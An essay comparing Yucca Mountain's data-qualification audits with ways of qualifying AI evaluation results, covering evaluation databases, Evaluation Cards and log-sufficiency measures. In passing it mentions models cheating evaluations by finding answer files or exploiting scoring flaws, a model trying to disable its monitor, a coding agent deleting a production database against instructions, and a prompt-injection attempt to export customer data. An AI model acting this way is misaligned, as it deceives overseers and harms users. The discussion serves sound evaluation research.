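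Voigt's team followed one set of volcanic-rock measurements through the system. The original, LA000000000099.001, was unqualified. After a review, the project issued LA000000000099.002 as qualified, and the auditors could trace it back through the qualification report to the original study. Because the two versions had different numbers, an old report that cited the unqualified one couldn't gain a better status by accident. In a report on earthquakes, the auditors found another data set whose qualification papers were in order but which still needed some verification. Its "to be verified" mark was missing and was added during the audit.

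When a new data set replaced an old one, the project was supposed to notify authors who had used the old one. A similar notice could have helped forecasters who had built on METR's uncorrected time horizons.

### The September 2003 audit

DOE's auditors spent September 8–19, 2003, in Las Vegas at Bechtel SAIC, the contractor producing the technical reports behind the licence application. They chose 12 of these reports, about a quarter of those available, and five were still drafts. In April, Bechtel SAIC's own managers had already opened a corrective action over the number of faults in its handling of data.

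The auditors rated three of the 12 products unsatisfactory for effectiveness and a fourth unsatisfactory for compliance with procedures. Carter and Esh count 11 potential deficiency reports, while Voigt's report lists 12.

Many of the faults were clerical. One report relied on four personal communications that nobody had put on record. Another gave a value in its conclusions that didn't match the database. Two data sets appeared as both inputs to and outputs of the same report. A reference database, meant to hold the project's accepted values, still had a figure for cracks in waste glass from an earlier edition of a report. That figure was outside the new edition's range. Several qualified data sets had no records road map, a fault that earlier deficiency reports had described.

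Carter and Esh also looked at the status of the 292 references in four of the reports:

| Status | References |
|---|---|
| Direct input, qualified | 4 |
| Direct input, to be verified | 17 |
| Technical Information | 7 |
| Reference Only | 262 |
| Qualified software | 2 |

Only 19% of the acknowledged direct inputs were qualified, despite the project's strict rule. But the 17 unfinished checks were at least visible, and the project still had time to complete them before it applied for a licence. The observers worried more about the "Technical Information" and "Reference Only" labels, because unqualified data could enter under either without being marked as unqualified.

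### How unqualified data came out as qualified

"Technical Information" meant information that served as a direct input but didn't meet the definition of data, such as physical constants, engineering handbooks and well-documented databases. It could be qualified or unqualified. "Reference Only" meant material that an author didn't use directly to address safety or waste isolation, and nobody had to qualify it. The project also required direct inputs to be qualified data, which nearly contradicted its definition of Technical Information.

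Staff training made this worse by implying that only measurements from the site counted as data, so a sorption coefficient from someone else's paper could be classed as Technical Information instead. DOE's 1991 amendment had done nearly the opposite by counting figures from journals as data.

The three products rated unsatisfactory for effectiveness got that rating mainly because they used data from other sources without marking it "to be verified". One used sorption coefficients and related measurements from five outside publications, another used porosities from six sources, and the third, on how waste glass breaks down, used test results from three. Voigt concluded that all of these counted as data and needed the mark. The authors had followed the project's own procedures, so the auditors attributed the fault to management and training.

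The clearest case of a changed status involves a single number, the size of a crack when it first forms. It came from a 1988 conference paper about cracks in steels and nickel alloys in hot water. A Yucca Mountain report on corrosion listed it as Technical Information. The number wasn't needed for the report's own model, but the report recommended it for use in others and so included it, unchanged, in an output data set alongside qualified data. That output was used in a model of how the waste containers degrade.

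That data set, LL030607012251.065, appears in Voigt's list of data sets that the project had previously classified as "Qualified". Anyone who looked up the crack size there would have seen a qualified source, although nobody had checked the number. If the data set had taken the lowest status among its inputs, it would have been unqualified, and somebody would probably have asked why. Even the observers, Carter and Esh, struggled with the labels, describing the same crack size as Reference Only in one passage and Technical Information in another.

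Some of the project's qualified data sets also lost that status when new procedures took effect. Staff changed the status of many existing data sets to "Technical Information", whether or not they had been qualified, so the label no longer showed which ones had been.

The "Reference Only" label caused a different problem, because authors could use unqualified data to justify leaving something out of a model. The corrosion report cites two data sets to argue that lead in the surrounding brine gives no reason for concern about cracking, so its model ignores lead. The authors labeled the data sets Reference Only because the numbers never went into the model. But if lead does contribute to cracking, leaving it out makes the containers look safer than they are. Carter and Esh described the difficulty as "how direct is direct", and the NRC asked DOE to address possible bias in how such data were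 selected.

Earlier deficiency reports had documented unqualified data entering under the labels "assumptions" and "accepted data", and another had raised the misuse of Technical Information. Authors had asked managers which label to use, so it would be unfair to call this evasion. Still, qualifying data is a lot of work, and a strict rule gives busy people a reason to prefer whichever label avoids it.

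The audit may also have missed some cases. Voigt's tables list 80 Technical Information references or data sets across the 12 products, and his team reviewed 16 of them. Fifty of the 80 belonged to a model of salts in the repository tunnels. The auditors reviewed none of those fifty and rated the model satisfactory on every count. Many of the fifty may have been harmless handbook values, but the audit can't show whether they were.

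### The overall grade and the later changes

Despite all this, the auditors judged the overall effectiveness of the project's handling of inputs satisfactory. They thought the process would produce reports good enough for the licence application, and the NRC's observers agreed within the limited scope of the audit. Neither group reported that an unqualified value had changed a safety conclusion.

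This is evidence against the worst reading of the audit, though it has limits. The auditors had little time to check whether the inputs suited their uses, and left most of that to an audit of the models in October. They did pass along one such question, about whether the corrosion report had enough justification for applying coefficients for cracking in steel to a different metal, Alloy 22. They found that it did not.

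The grades are also ambiguous. Voigt took "adequacy" to mean that the project's procedures included the higher-level requirements. Carter and Esh took it to mean that the data were adequate for their intended use. They complain that nobody had properly defined the grades and warn that the problems together could harm the quality of the licence application.

Four years later, DOE hired the consultancy InfoZen to assess the quality programme. InfoZen's *Yucca Mountain Project Quality Assurance Program Review and Implementation Assessment* (2007) calls the newer data qualification reports "methodical and well-documented". The project had written them in response to complaints about traceability. Staff could evidently do the job well once they had clear instructions and enough time. But InfoZen looked mainly at current work and didn't set out to reassess the older data.

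InfoZen also found the programme too complicated. Several organizations had their own top-level quality documents, and some had issued duplicate procedures. Quality staff tended to step in when managers fell short. InfoZen recalls that commercial nuclear power had developed the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s, until an NRC study concluded that the people doing the work, not the inspectors, are responsible for its quality. An AI developer with a separate qualification team could develop the same problem if evaluators start leaving their mistakes for the checkers to find.

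DOE then relaxed part of the rule. According to the revision history in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Quality Assurance Requirements and Description* (2008), subsection 3.2.1C now permits unqualified data as design input and adds a requirement for licence application data. The revision history gives no reason, but DOE may have wanted engineers to start designing with unqualified data while keeping a separate control on what went to the regulator. That would be a narrower version of the strict view, with checking concentrated on the decision that matters most.

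The same revision adds "direct input" to the glossary, five years after the audit exposed confusion over the term. It also removes a requirement to work out how widespread a quality problem is. In 2003, missing road maps had turned out to be more widespread than first thought.

Congress ended federal funding for the site in 2011, before the NRC had granted a licence. The NRC therefore never decided whether the evidence was good enough, which would have been the final test of the strict rule.

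### What each route would mean for an AI result

Suppose the developer in the invented example wants to qualify its score of 31% on 40 research tasks.

In peer review, people who didn't run the test would read the transcripts, settings and scoring code, then record whether they accept the score and for what use. This takes few resources because nobody has to run the model again. But the reviewers can only examine what the team kept, and they may not read all of it. Eight of the 200 runs crashed. A reviewer who reads 20 random transcripts has about a 42% chance of missing every crash, so reviewers should search for error messages before sampling.

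Corroborating data would be other existing results that support the 31%, such as a score on a different set of research tasks. The coding score in the invented index supports it only weakly, because it measures a different skill on an earlier checkpoint. Two scores from one harness also corroborate each other less than they seem to, because a single bug could distort both. When METR based part of its judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's benchmark scores, it was relying on corroboration from the developer. Under DOE's rules, someone would have had to explain in writing why those scores supported the claim.

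Confirmatory testing would mean having the evaluation run again, preferably by a different team. The two teams should agree beforehand on how close the scores must be. Suppose the second team's score is 27%, four percentage points away from the first team's. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 4.5 points, so a four-point gap is unremarkable. But if the five attempts at a task nearly always have the same outcome, a rerun of the same tasks should give almost the same score. A four-point gap would then suggest that the teams used different settings, or even different checkpoints.

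Repeating the same test does little to show whether it measures research ability. To check that, the developer needs a different test and has to make sure it measures the same ability. GPT-6 Astra got very different ARC-AGI-3 scores in two harnesses, but neither score is evidence against the other, because the model was working under different conditions.

To demonstrate an equivalent quality programme, the developer would have to show that the people who produced the result worked under controls as good as its own. It might accept an outside laboratory's scores after inspecting how the laboratory fixes its settings, keeps logs, tests graders and handles corrections. This is the most practical route for a developer with thousands of results, since one inspection can cover many of them, but it is also the easiest to abuse. A good programme can still produce a bad result, so Livermore also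 required a technical review of the data.

For a score that could decide a release, a rerun by a second team and a review of the transcripts would be a strong combination of checks. A score for an internal progress chart needs much less. Whichever checks the developer uses, it should apply the lesson of the lead data and treat any result that justifies leaving out a risk as a direct input. If a developer drops a cyberattack scenario from its risk report because of an unchecked test, the test has affected the conclusion even though its score appears in no calculation.

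### Where the comparison fails

A good porosity measurement stays useful for decades because rock changes little, but an AI model can be replaced within months. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI had launched a replacement by September. One Yucca Mountain procedure gave staff a year to complete a records road map. At that pace, a developer would still be working on the paperwork for a model after replacing it.

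Developers can save time by separately qualifying the parts of an evaluation that they can reuse across models, such as the task set, harness and grader, much as the Yucca Mountain project kept a separate category for qualified software. Each new model would then need a shorter check that the team ran the right checkpoint with the right settings and kept every result. This only works while the test still suits the new model. A harness that was fair to one model may limit the next one's performance, and a more capable model may find ways to cheat that nobody looked for before.

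Geologists can usually make a result more reliable by measuring a rock sample again, but a model can cheat on an evaluation, for example by searching for the answer file. If it exploits the same flaw in the scoring every time, a confirmatory test will closely reproduce the inflated score. Agreement between the two scores then proves very little, so the second team has to read transcripts or change the method.

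The strict rule is cautious when it excludes an unqualified score that makes a model look safe, but it is more dangerous when the unqualified result is bad news. Leaving out an unchecked report that the model tried to disable its monitor could be reckless, especially if the release is days away and the check would take weeks. A sensible version of the rule would let an unchecked warning delay a decision, but require a qualified result before anyone dismisses it.

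The biggest difference is that the NRC could have refused a licence. DOE therefore had a strong reason to listen to the NRC's observers, who could point out that the project's labels didn't match the NRC's published guidance on existing data. In the United States, a developer doesn't need a regulator's licence to release a frontier AI model. A developer that adopts the strict rule also writes the definitions of "qualified" and "direct input", and can change them in the week before a launch. Under OpenAI's guidelines, senior leaders could veto a training run, but they work for the company that wants to train the model.

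## The case for recording every result and showing what is missing

A strict rule only helps if enough results can pass it. Yucca Mountain's staff had worked under such a rule for years, yet most of the direct inputs that the NRC's observers counted were still unqualified. Published AI results would do much worse, because most are reported without even the basic test settings.

The permissive alternative is to record every result, checked or unchecked, and show what is missing next to the score. The most developed version comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation. In *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the coalition regards a published result as something the evaluator has claimed and an empty field as something the evaluator hasn't claimed, and counts neither as an error. If a developer didn't publish a number, the coalition leaves the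 cell empty rather than estimating the number. The coalition is building a public research database, so using its approach in safety cases goes beyond what it set out to do.

### What a strict entry rule would exclude

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes the coalition's database and its schema, the list of fields that each record can or must have. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results from papers, leaderboards and the logs of evaluation software, in 31 formats. Contributors can submit a record with most fields missing, because a standard that required every field would exclude existing results.

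A rule that required a named inference platform, the service that ran the model, would exclude most of the database. The platform matters because the same model can give different answers on different services, but it is recorded for only about 2,400 of the database's 230,000 runs (1%). Some of the other runs may have used local software, which has a separate field. If each of the 31 formats counts equally, the platform appears in 27% of records on average, so the biggest sources must generally report it less often.

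Someone could run the tests again instead. Batzner and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $221,000 at mid-range prices. The estimate excludes agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Those would cost far more. Missing settings may be a bigger obstacle than money, because a rerun without the original settings produces a new result and can't confirm the old one.

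Asking evaluators to fill in longer forms hasn't worked well either. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that checklists and similar documents duplicate work and that few people have adopted them.

The permissive approach is also better than the strict one for reporting bad news, because an unchecked warning would go into the record on the day someone wrote it, marked to show what is missing.

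### What a record contains

The record below is shortened from a real one in the database. It gives the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (`crfm`) ran the test with its own harness, HELM.

| Block | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Record | ID | `helm_capabilities/openai_gpt-4o-2024-11-20/1777589796.7306352` |
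| Source | Source type | `documentation` |
| Source | Evaluator relationship | `third_party` |
| Source | Organization | `crfm` |
| Harness | Name | HELM |
| Harness | Version | unknown |
| Model | Model ID | `openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20` |
| Model | Inference platform | unknown |
| Result | Test | MMLU-Pro |
| Result | Scale | 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Result | Score | 0.713 |

The two "unknown" entries show what information is missing. A strict rule might have excluded this record because of them, and readers would have lost a usable score from a well-known university group.

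The source block has separate fields for how the number reached the database and who ran the test. The source type here is `documentation` because a contributor copied the score from a leaderboard. If the contributor had run the test, it would be `evaluation_run`. The evaluator relationship is `third_party` because Stanford is independent of OpenAI. The other main values are `first_party`, for a developer testing its own model, and `self`, for contributors who ran the test themselves. The long number at the end of the ID is the record's creation time, in this case April 30, 2026. The test date has its own optional field, so an old result can look new if that field is blank.

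The model block records which model was tested and how the tester reached it, either through a hosted service or with software on the tester's own machines. A separate block, omitted from the shortened record above, holds the generation settings. These include the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. All the settings are optional, and contributors are supposed to leave out any they don't know, so that nobody mistakes a default for the value actually used.

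Another block explains what the score means, starting with whether high or low is good. A score of 0.31 would be good on a test of how often a model writes toxic text, but poor on a coding test. The name of a metric can also be ambiguous. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is

perplexity = e^(L/N),

where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some researchers count N in words and others in tokens, the fragments of words that models process. With the same L, a model called Llama-2-7B gets 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Researchers use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it, so anyone who compared those two numbers might see damage where there was none.

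Finally, an optional companion file holds the data for each task, including the prompt, the model's answer and its score. Batzner and colleagues used these files to compare official HELM results for three older models with their own reruns on 14 benchmarks. On one benchmark about matching product listings, the official results and the reruns each covered 1,000 questions with identical ID numbers but had no questions in common. An update to a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows, so the same random seed picked different questions.

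On another benchmark, the official record for the model Pythia-6.9B contained only empty answers, all scored zero. Each answer had begun with a line break, which the harness treated as the end of the answer. The companion file showed that the answers were empty, but the team had to search HELM's own files to find out why. A headline score alone would not have revealed either problem.

### Two scores for one model

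In 2023, people noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B had two different scores on MMLU, an older version of the test in the sample record: 63.7 in HELM and 48.8 in another harness, lm-eval-harness. The AI company Hugging Face traced the difference to the harnesses in a blog post. Batzner and colleagues use the episode to show how their database handles conflicting scores. It keeps both, each with its own ID and the name of its harness, and the maintainers don't choose between them. If someone submitted a third score without naming the harness, the software would warn them but still accept the record. Analysts who need to know the harness could then filter that record out.

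Keeping both scores would be useful in a safety case. A developer who wanted a model to look too weak to be dangerous could otherwise quote 48.8 and leave out 63.7. If both are recorded, a reviewer can ask why the report uses the lower one.

Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody may edit it, because later analyses may depend on the old value. Someone who finds a minor error adds a new record, and the two records link to each other through the `superseded_by` and `preceded_by` fields. If the score should never have gone in, or its source was faulty, the record gets a retraction flag and a brief reason, but it stays in the database so people can still reproduce earlier work. When two parties disagree about whether a test was fair, both results stay and the maintainers mark the contested one as disputed.

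METR could have used something like this when it corrected its time horizons in March 2026. But the correction rules are still a proposal, and no dispute had tested them when Batzner and colleagues wrote. They also include no way to notify people who have used a record. A forecaster who downloaded a score in January would have to look it up again to learn that someone had replaced it in March.

### How Evaluation Cards trace and flag scores

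Evaluation Cards are the coalition's public display for these records, still in beta according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*. The software combines the run records with descriptions of benchmarks and basic facts about models. It also replaces the usual trio of model, benchmark and score with a path of up to five levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
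| Composite | A published collection of benchmarks, if the score comes from one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that test | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

This is the path behind the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH. The claim alone doesn't show that the score covers only one part of one test. Three organizations have reported GPT-5 scores on the whole of MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

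The path also helps separate averages from the scores that went into them. The full version of the GPT-4o record above contains scores for five benchmarks and their mean, 0.634. Evaluation Cards label the mean as a summary and leave it out of averages across the database, because including it would count the same tests twice.

The software then computes four signals. Reproducibility depends on whether a few basic settings are present. For an ordinary result r,

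G(r) = 1 − p(temperature, r) × p(maximum length, r),

where p is 1 if the record contains the setting and 0 if it doesn't. One missing setting makes G equal to 1, which flags the result. For agentic tests, the record also needs the harness, the plan for the evaluation and its limits.

Completeness measures how well the available documents describe a benchmark. It is the average score over 28 fields, which cover matters such as the benchmark's purpose, intended uses and known limitations:

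C(b) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₈) / 28.

Each s is 1 for a filled-in field, 0 for an empty one, and 0.5 for a field with two of its four parts filled in. The quality of the contents does not affect the score.

Provenance shows who reported the score, whether anyone else has reported one, and which risks are associated with the benchmark. It is not calculated with a formula.

Comparability is about disagreement. The software flags a set of scores for the same model, path and metric when

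(highest score − lowest score) / (top of the scale − bottom of the scale) > 0.05.

On a scale from 0 to 100%, that means a gap of more than five percentage points. The software makes this comparison both between setups used by one organization and between organizations.

Reuel and colleagues want readers to see what evaluators chose to report. They don't try to enforce a standard, and none of the signals leads to a grade or a pass mark.

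### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 101,955 results for 5,816 models. Their main percentages have very different denominators:

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark path and metric |
| Only one party has reported a score | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Organizations' scores differ by more than 5% of the scale | 51.9% | 181 combinations that several organizations scored |
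| Basic settings present in developers' own reports | 0.0% on average | 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider reported |
| Basic settings present in outsiders' reports | 16.6% on average | The same 180 pairs |

The first row is the best argument against a strict entry rule for public results, because a rule that required only these settings would admit 1,763 of the 50,461 combinations. Even those might be impossible to repeat exactly, since the signal doesn't cover the random seed or the hardware. Every agentic result lacked both the plan and the limits, which matters for safety cases because developers often use agentic tests to look for dangerous abilities.

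But the audit can't show that developers are hiding anything, because a setting missing from the database may still be in the original source. A developer might give the temperature in an appendix that the copying software never reads. Reuel and colleagues reply that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is a fair defence of their platform, but settings could still be lost between a developer's document and the database. The difference between 0.0% and 16.6% could have a similar cause, since evaluation software saves settings automatically and a table in a launch post usually doesn't include them.

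The second row strengthens the case for recording every result, because when only one party has reported on a pair, a strict rule that rejects that party's records leaves no results for that pair. The share of pairs that only the developer has reported ranges from 0.8% for safety benchmarks to 15.1% for agentic ones.

People could easily misquote the 51.9%. It represents 94 of 181 combinations, which are a tiny and probably unusual part of the database, so it is weak evidence of how often scores would diverge if outsiders repeated every evaluation. The audit gives a much lower figure, 7.2%, for the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs that several parties reported. Many of those parties probably used different metrics or parts of the benchmark, so their scores could not be compared.

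Some of the disagreements may also come from mismatched names. In a manual check of sampled names, the matching software was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that treating two benchmarks as one could inflate the number of flags. Their example of a large disagreement is Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so both scores could be right if the two organizations tested different ones.

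The audit also found that the median benchmark was only 10.7% complete, with three of 28 fields filled in. This probably reflects the project more than the benchmarks, because only 211 of the 635 had a matching description for the software to read. Among the benchmarks with scores for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete.

An undated copy of the project's home page, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, reports an undisclosed setup item in 78% of results, out of 134,652 combinations. The drop from 96.5% doesn't show that developers have become more open, because the project now looks at a different list of settings in a bigger database. A risk report that cites either figure should give its date and denominator.

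### STREAM and the measurement institutes' guidance

Other groups have concentrated on what an evaluator should disclose. STREAM is a standard for reporting evaluations in the documents that developers publish about their models. Reuel and colleagues compare it with their own format and 14 other tools. They find that STREAM partly covers what a report should contain but performs none of the other five functions they list, such as storing the data from each run or monitoring how the whole field reports. They give their own format full marks in all six columns, so their table isn't a neutral ranking. An author could also use STREAM and Every Eval Ever together, by following STREAM when writing the report and putting the underlying results in a database.

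Government bodies have a looser set of recommendations. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* comes from an international network of AI measurement institutes, whose members include bodies in Canada, France, Singapore and the European Union. It proposes five minimum disclosures, and the coalition's tools cover some of them better than others:

| Minimum disclosure | Where the coalition's tools record it |
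|---|---|
| Purpose of the evaluation and the uses it applies to | The benchmark's description, but no dedicated field for a particular run |
| Method | Harness, metric and optional data for each task |
| Model and settings | Model block and optional generation settings |
| Uncertainty and limitations | Optional error bars, and limitations in the benchmark's description |
| Conflicts of interest | Only the evaluator relationship |

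The first row matters most in a safety case. Readers can't tell from a benchmark's general purpose why a developer ran it before a particular release or which decision the score was meant to inform. The last row also gives too little detail. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol would be listed as third-party, with no indication that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

The network also wants error bars on almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. This is a problem for the coalition's five-point threshold, which ignores sampling error. If two testers each gave that model 100 new questions of the same kind, their scores would differ by more than five points about 30% of the time by chance alone. Chance still matters, though less, when both testers use the same questions, as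 they do with most public benchmarks.

The two groups differ most on secrecy. The network favours openness by default, but it wants evaluators to withhold dangerous test questions, methods for getting around safeguards, and enough of each test to stop developers from training on it. Trusted bodies could see more than the public, and the developer more still. An evaluator that leaves a gap in the public record might therefore be acting responsibly. The network also warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming or hold back innovation, which puts it closer to the permissive view than the strict one.

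### Self-declared fields

The accuracy of most of the record depends on the honesty and care of whoever fills it in. The database's software checks that a submission has the required fields in the right format, but it can't verify that a run reported at temperature 0.7 actually used that setting. Batzner and colleagues accept that errors and inconsistencies are likely in a project that relies on volunteers.

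The evaluator relationship field is a good example, because both the provenance signal and the comparison of developers with outsiders depend on it. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a set of working notes from July 2026, lists inconsistent use of this field as an open problem. LLM Stats collects scores that other people produced, so a contributor could easily mislabel a developer's score from that site as third-party. A proposed fix would base the label on who produced the score, but it was still waiting for approval on July 16.

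The notes leave open whether "unknown" is the right entry for a missing value in every kind of field. In at least one case, the software records a missing value as a result. When it converts logs from lm-eval-harness and finds no numeric score for a question, it records a score of 0.0 and marks the answer as wrong. This is the same error as counting the eight crashed runs in the invented example as failures. It makes a model look weaker than it is, which is the dangerous direction for an error in a safety case.

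A correct third-party label doesn't mean that anyone checked the result. The zeros for Pythia-6.9B were official results from a respected outside group, but they occurred because the harness had cut off the answers. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* calls a published safety score "a claim, not an audited fact" and says that the cards don't certify models or replace an audit.

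### Warnings that readers can ignore

Showing a gap doesn't stop anyone from using the score. A permissive record would contain all three inputs to the invented index, with the harness and checkpoint fields left empty for the employee's guess. The developer could still calculate the index, compare it with the threshold and put the answer in the risk report.

The warnings are also too common to be much use. When 96.5% of results have the same flag, it barely helps a reader decide which ones to avoid, and a developer can point out that nearly all other results have it too. The "to be verified" marks at Yucca Mountain were more useful because somebody had to clear them before the project could submit its licence application.

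Reuel and colleagues recognize a related danger, that developers will present a mostly complete card as proof of a good evaluation. They therefore state that completeness measures only documentation, and they refuse to give grades, but they admit that they can't fully prevent the misreading. The policymakers' guide likewise tells readers not to treat a high score with weak signals as strong evidence. The maintainers of a public database may be unable to do more than this, since they have no authority over the people who use it. A developer controls its own risk report, so it could also require the report to explain each gap in a direct input.

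To show what is missing, a record of evaluation results would have to include the reason each field is empty. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* treats an undisclosed detail as a claim "deliberately not made". But the evaluator may have withheld the detail for security, never written it down, or published it somewhere the software didn't search. A reviewer can ask to see a withheld detail in confidence, but one that nobody wrote down may be impossible to recover.

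How much an empty field matters also depends on what the developer wants to conclude. Not knowing the temperature might leave a score uncertain by a few points, which matters only if the model is close to the threshold. An unknown checkpoint is worse, because the score may belong to a different model from the one the developer plans to release.

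## The case for judging each result against the claim it supports

On the third view, a result has no status of its own. A reviewer can only say whether a particular result is good enough for a particular claim. That would explain why an empty field in a result's record can leave one conclusion unsupported without affecting another.

Suppose a company tests an AI agent by asking it to delete 30 inactive customer accounts. The log records every command, its arguments, its output and the accounts that disappeared. This is good evidence that the agent completed the task, but poor evidence that it stayed within its permissions, because the log doesn't record them. Someone may have authorised the deletions, or the system may simply not have prevented them. Even if a second person checked every line, found no errors and marked the log as qualified, the claim about permissions would still be unsupported.

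Investigators can face the same problem after a real incident. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* that a reader can later establish that the agent acted, but perhaps not on whose authority, under which policy or why.

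The idea is related to validity, which *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) calls construct validity. AI tests often have poor validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. Slightly under half came with no reasoning or evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

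*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that about three-quarters of both the AI-ethics and the AI-safety papers it analysed raise concerns about whether evidence supports safety claims. In one of its examples, a probe (a tool for reading information from inside a model) seems to detect whether a sentence is true but may instead be detecting whether it contains a negation. The probe's accuracy score could then support the claim that it separates these sentences, but not the claim that it detects truth.

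Two proposals from 2026 address a narrower question, which is whether the records of a test are sufficient to support a claim about it.

### Solozobov's reconstructability measure

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, a July preprint, measures whether someone who wasn't present could reconstruct the agent's decision from the log. He lists eight properties of a decision, each with its own required evidence:

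| Property | Evidence the log needs | A claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Tool, arguments, result and resulting change | The agent completed the task |
| Permission recoverability | Action requested, whether the system allowed it, the rule applied, who gave the authority | The agent had permission |
| Monitor visibility | Type of view the monitor had, exact content it saw, its score | The monitor judged the action safe |
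| Policy-state visibility | Policy version, settings in force, link to the time of the decision | The agent complied with the policy |
| Responsibility attribution | Agent that acted, step where the action began, any delegation or human approval | A particular agent caused the outcome |
| Counterfactual replayability | Inputs to the decision, random seed or known limits on randomness, a way to find the run | The outcome wasn't a fluke |
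| Claim sufficiency | The exact claim, the properties it needs, the evidence found for them | Any claim in a safety case |
| Evaluation-awareness confounding | Signs that this was a test, signs that the model noticed, its reasoning | The model would behave this way outside a test |

The score for each property is

r = (required items in the log that someone can link to this decision) / (all required items).

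The deletion log has all four items for action recoverability, so it scores 1. For permission recoverability it has only one item, the action requested, so it scores 0.25. A permission notice elsewhere in the log would raise that score only if a reader could connect it to the deletions. An item that exists but can't be inspected by outsiders, such as a model's hidden reasoning, counts as absent but gets the label "opaque". That label would partly address the complaint that Evaluation Cards don't show why a field is empty.

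The score for a claim is the lowest score among the properties it needs. If each claim needs only the obvious property, the deletion log scores 1 for "the agent completed the task" and 0.25 for "the agent stayed within its permissions". A log that scores 1 on seven properties and 0 on the eighth averages 0.875, but it can't support a claim that depends on the eighth. Solozobov therefore wants evaluators to publish all eight scores, never the average alone.

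An Evidence Sufficiency Card records these scores for one decision. It also records the claims under review, the missing evidence, what the monitor could see, and whether anyone could rerun the decision under different conditions.

Solozobov also defines an "overclaim gap" for two sets of records, A and B, that report the same outcome:

G(A, B) = |R(A) − R(B)|,

where R is the score for the claim. Suppose a second company's agent deletes the same accounts, but its log contains all four permission items. Both companies would report a success, yet the gap for the permission claim is 0.75. For the claim that the agent completed the task, it is zero. A gap of zero doesn't make either log adequate, because two equally empty logs would also have no gap.

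These scores don't measure whether a claim is true. The second log would score 1 even if it clearly showed that the agent broke its permissions.

### Four logs and a release check

Solozobov's released software is cruder than this design. It checks 12 fields for a whole log, gives each field 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, and averages them. It then gives a verdict of insufficient, conditional or sufficient for the named decision. He ran it on four logs that look much alike at first glance, since in each case an agent finished a run and left a usable record:

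| Log | Score | Verdict | Fields that held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public coding session | 0.458 | Insufficient | Task scope, model version, scorer or monitor identity, two replay fields |
| Public web-research session | 0.458 | Insufficient | Task scope, model version, raw messages and tool calls, two replay fields |
| Real harness log with a mock model | 0.667 | Conditional | Model version, two replay fields |
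| Synthetic log | 0.833 | Conditional | One replay field |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the third view. Both logs score 0.458, but the coding session's log doesn't identify a scorer or monitor, so it would be a poor basis for a claim about monitoring. The web-research session's log has gaps in its record of what the agent did, which would make it a poor basis for a claim about the agent's actions. The average doesn't reflect this difference because the released software weights all 12 fields equally, whatever the claim.

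Even the score of 0.458 overstates what the two public logs contain, because two of the 12 fields it counts don't come from the logs. The person running the software supplies the purpose of the evaluation, and the software adds its own statement of what the log can't support. Without those two fields, both logs would score 0.35.

The release check used two synthetic logs of the same billing exchange, with the same recorded success. The raw log scored 0.542. The other log added the exact model version, details of the scorer, a named monitor and the monitor's scores, which raised its score to 0.667. The check's setting required the identity of a scorer or monitor, so it blocked the raw log, which identified neither, and passed the other. A stricter setting would have blocked both, since neither could receive more than a conditional verdict.

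This shows that the software works as intended, but it is very limited evidence that the measure would improve a real safety decision. Solozobov, the sole author, used existing logs and examples bundled with the software and didn't run any new models. The four logs record different tasks, so the spread from 0.458 to 0.833 is not an overclaim gap, and he hasn't yet measured that gap as he defines it. His protocol also calls for rerunning decisions under changed conditions, such as different permissions. He hasn't done this either, and none of the logs contained enough information to do it properly.

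### What EIO-Agents adds to provenance

In *EIO-Agents*, an October proposal for a common evaluation record, Bousetouane (2026) argues that provenance is necessary but not sufficient, because knowing where evidence came from doesn't settle what it can prove. For example, a log might contain an authentic message in which an attacker tells an agent to export customer data. The message proves that someone attempted an attack, but not that the agent obeyed. To establish that the agent obeyed, a reader needs evidence of something it did, such as its call to the export tool.

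Provenance also can't fix a vague claim. Two tools may both report "hallucination", although one looks for figures missing from the retrieved documents and the other asks a model whether the answer sounds made up. Full run logs wouldn't make the two scores comparable.

Bousetouane's record therefore adds four things:

- **The predicate** is the exact behaviour that the evaluator says occurred or didn't occur. Each of the 58 standard predicates has a version number and a list of the evidence it requires.
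- **The evidence** comes with labels for its type and source, which determine whether it can prove what the agent did or only provide context.
- **The decider** is code, a person or an AI model, including a jury of several models.
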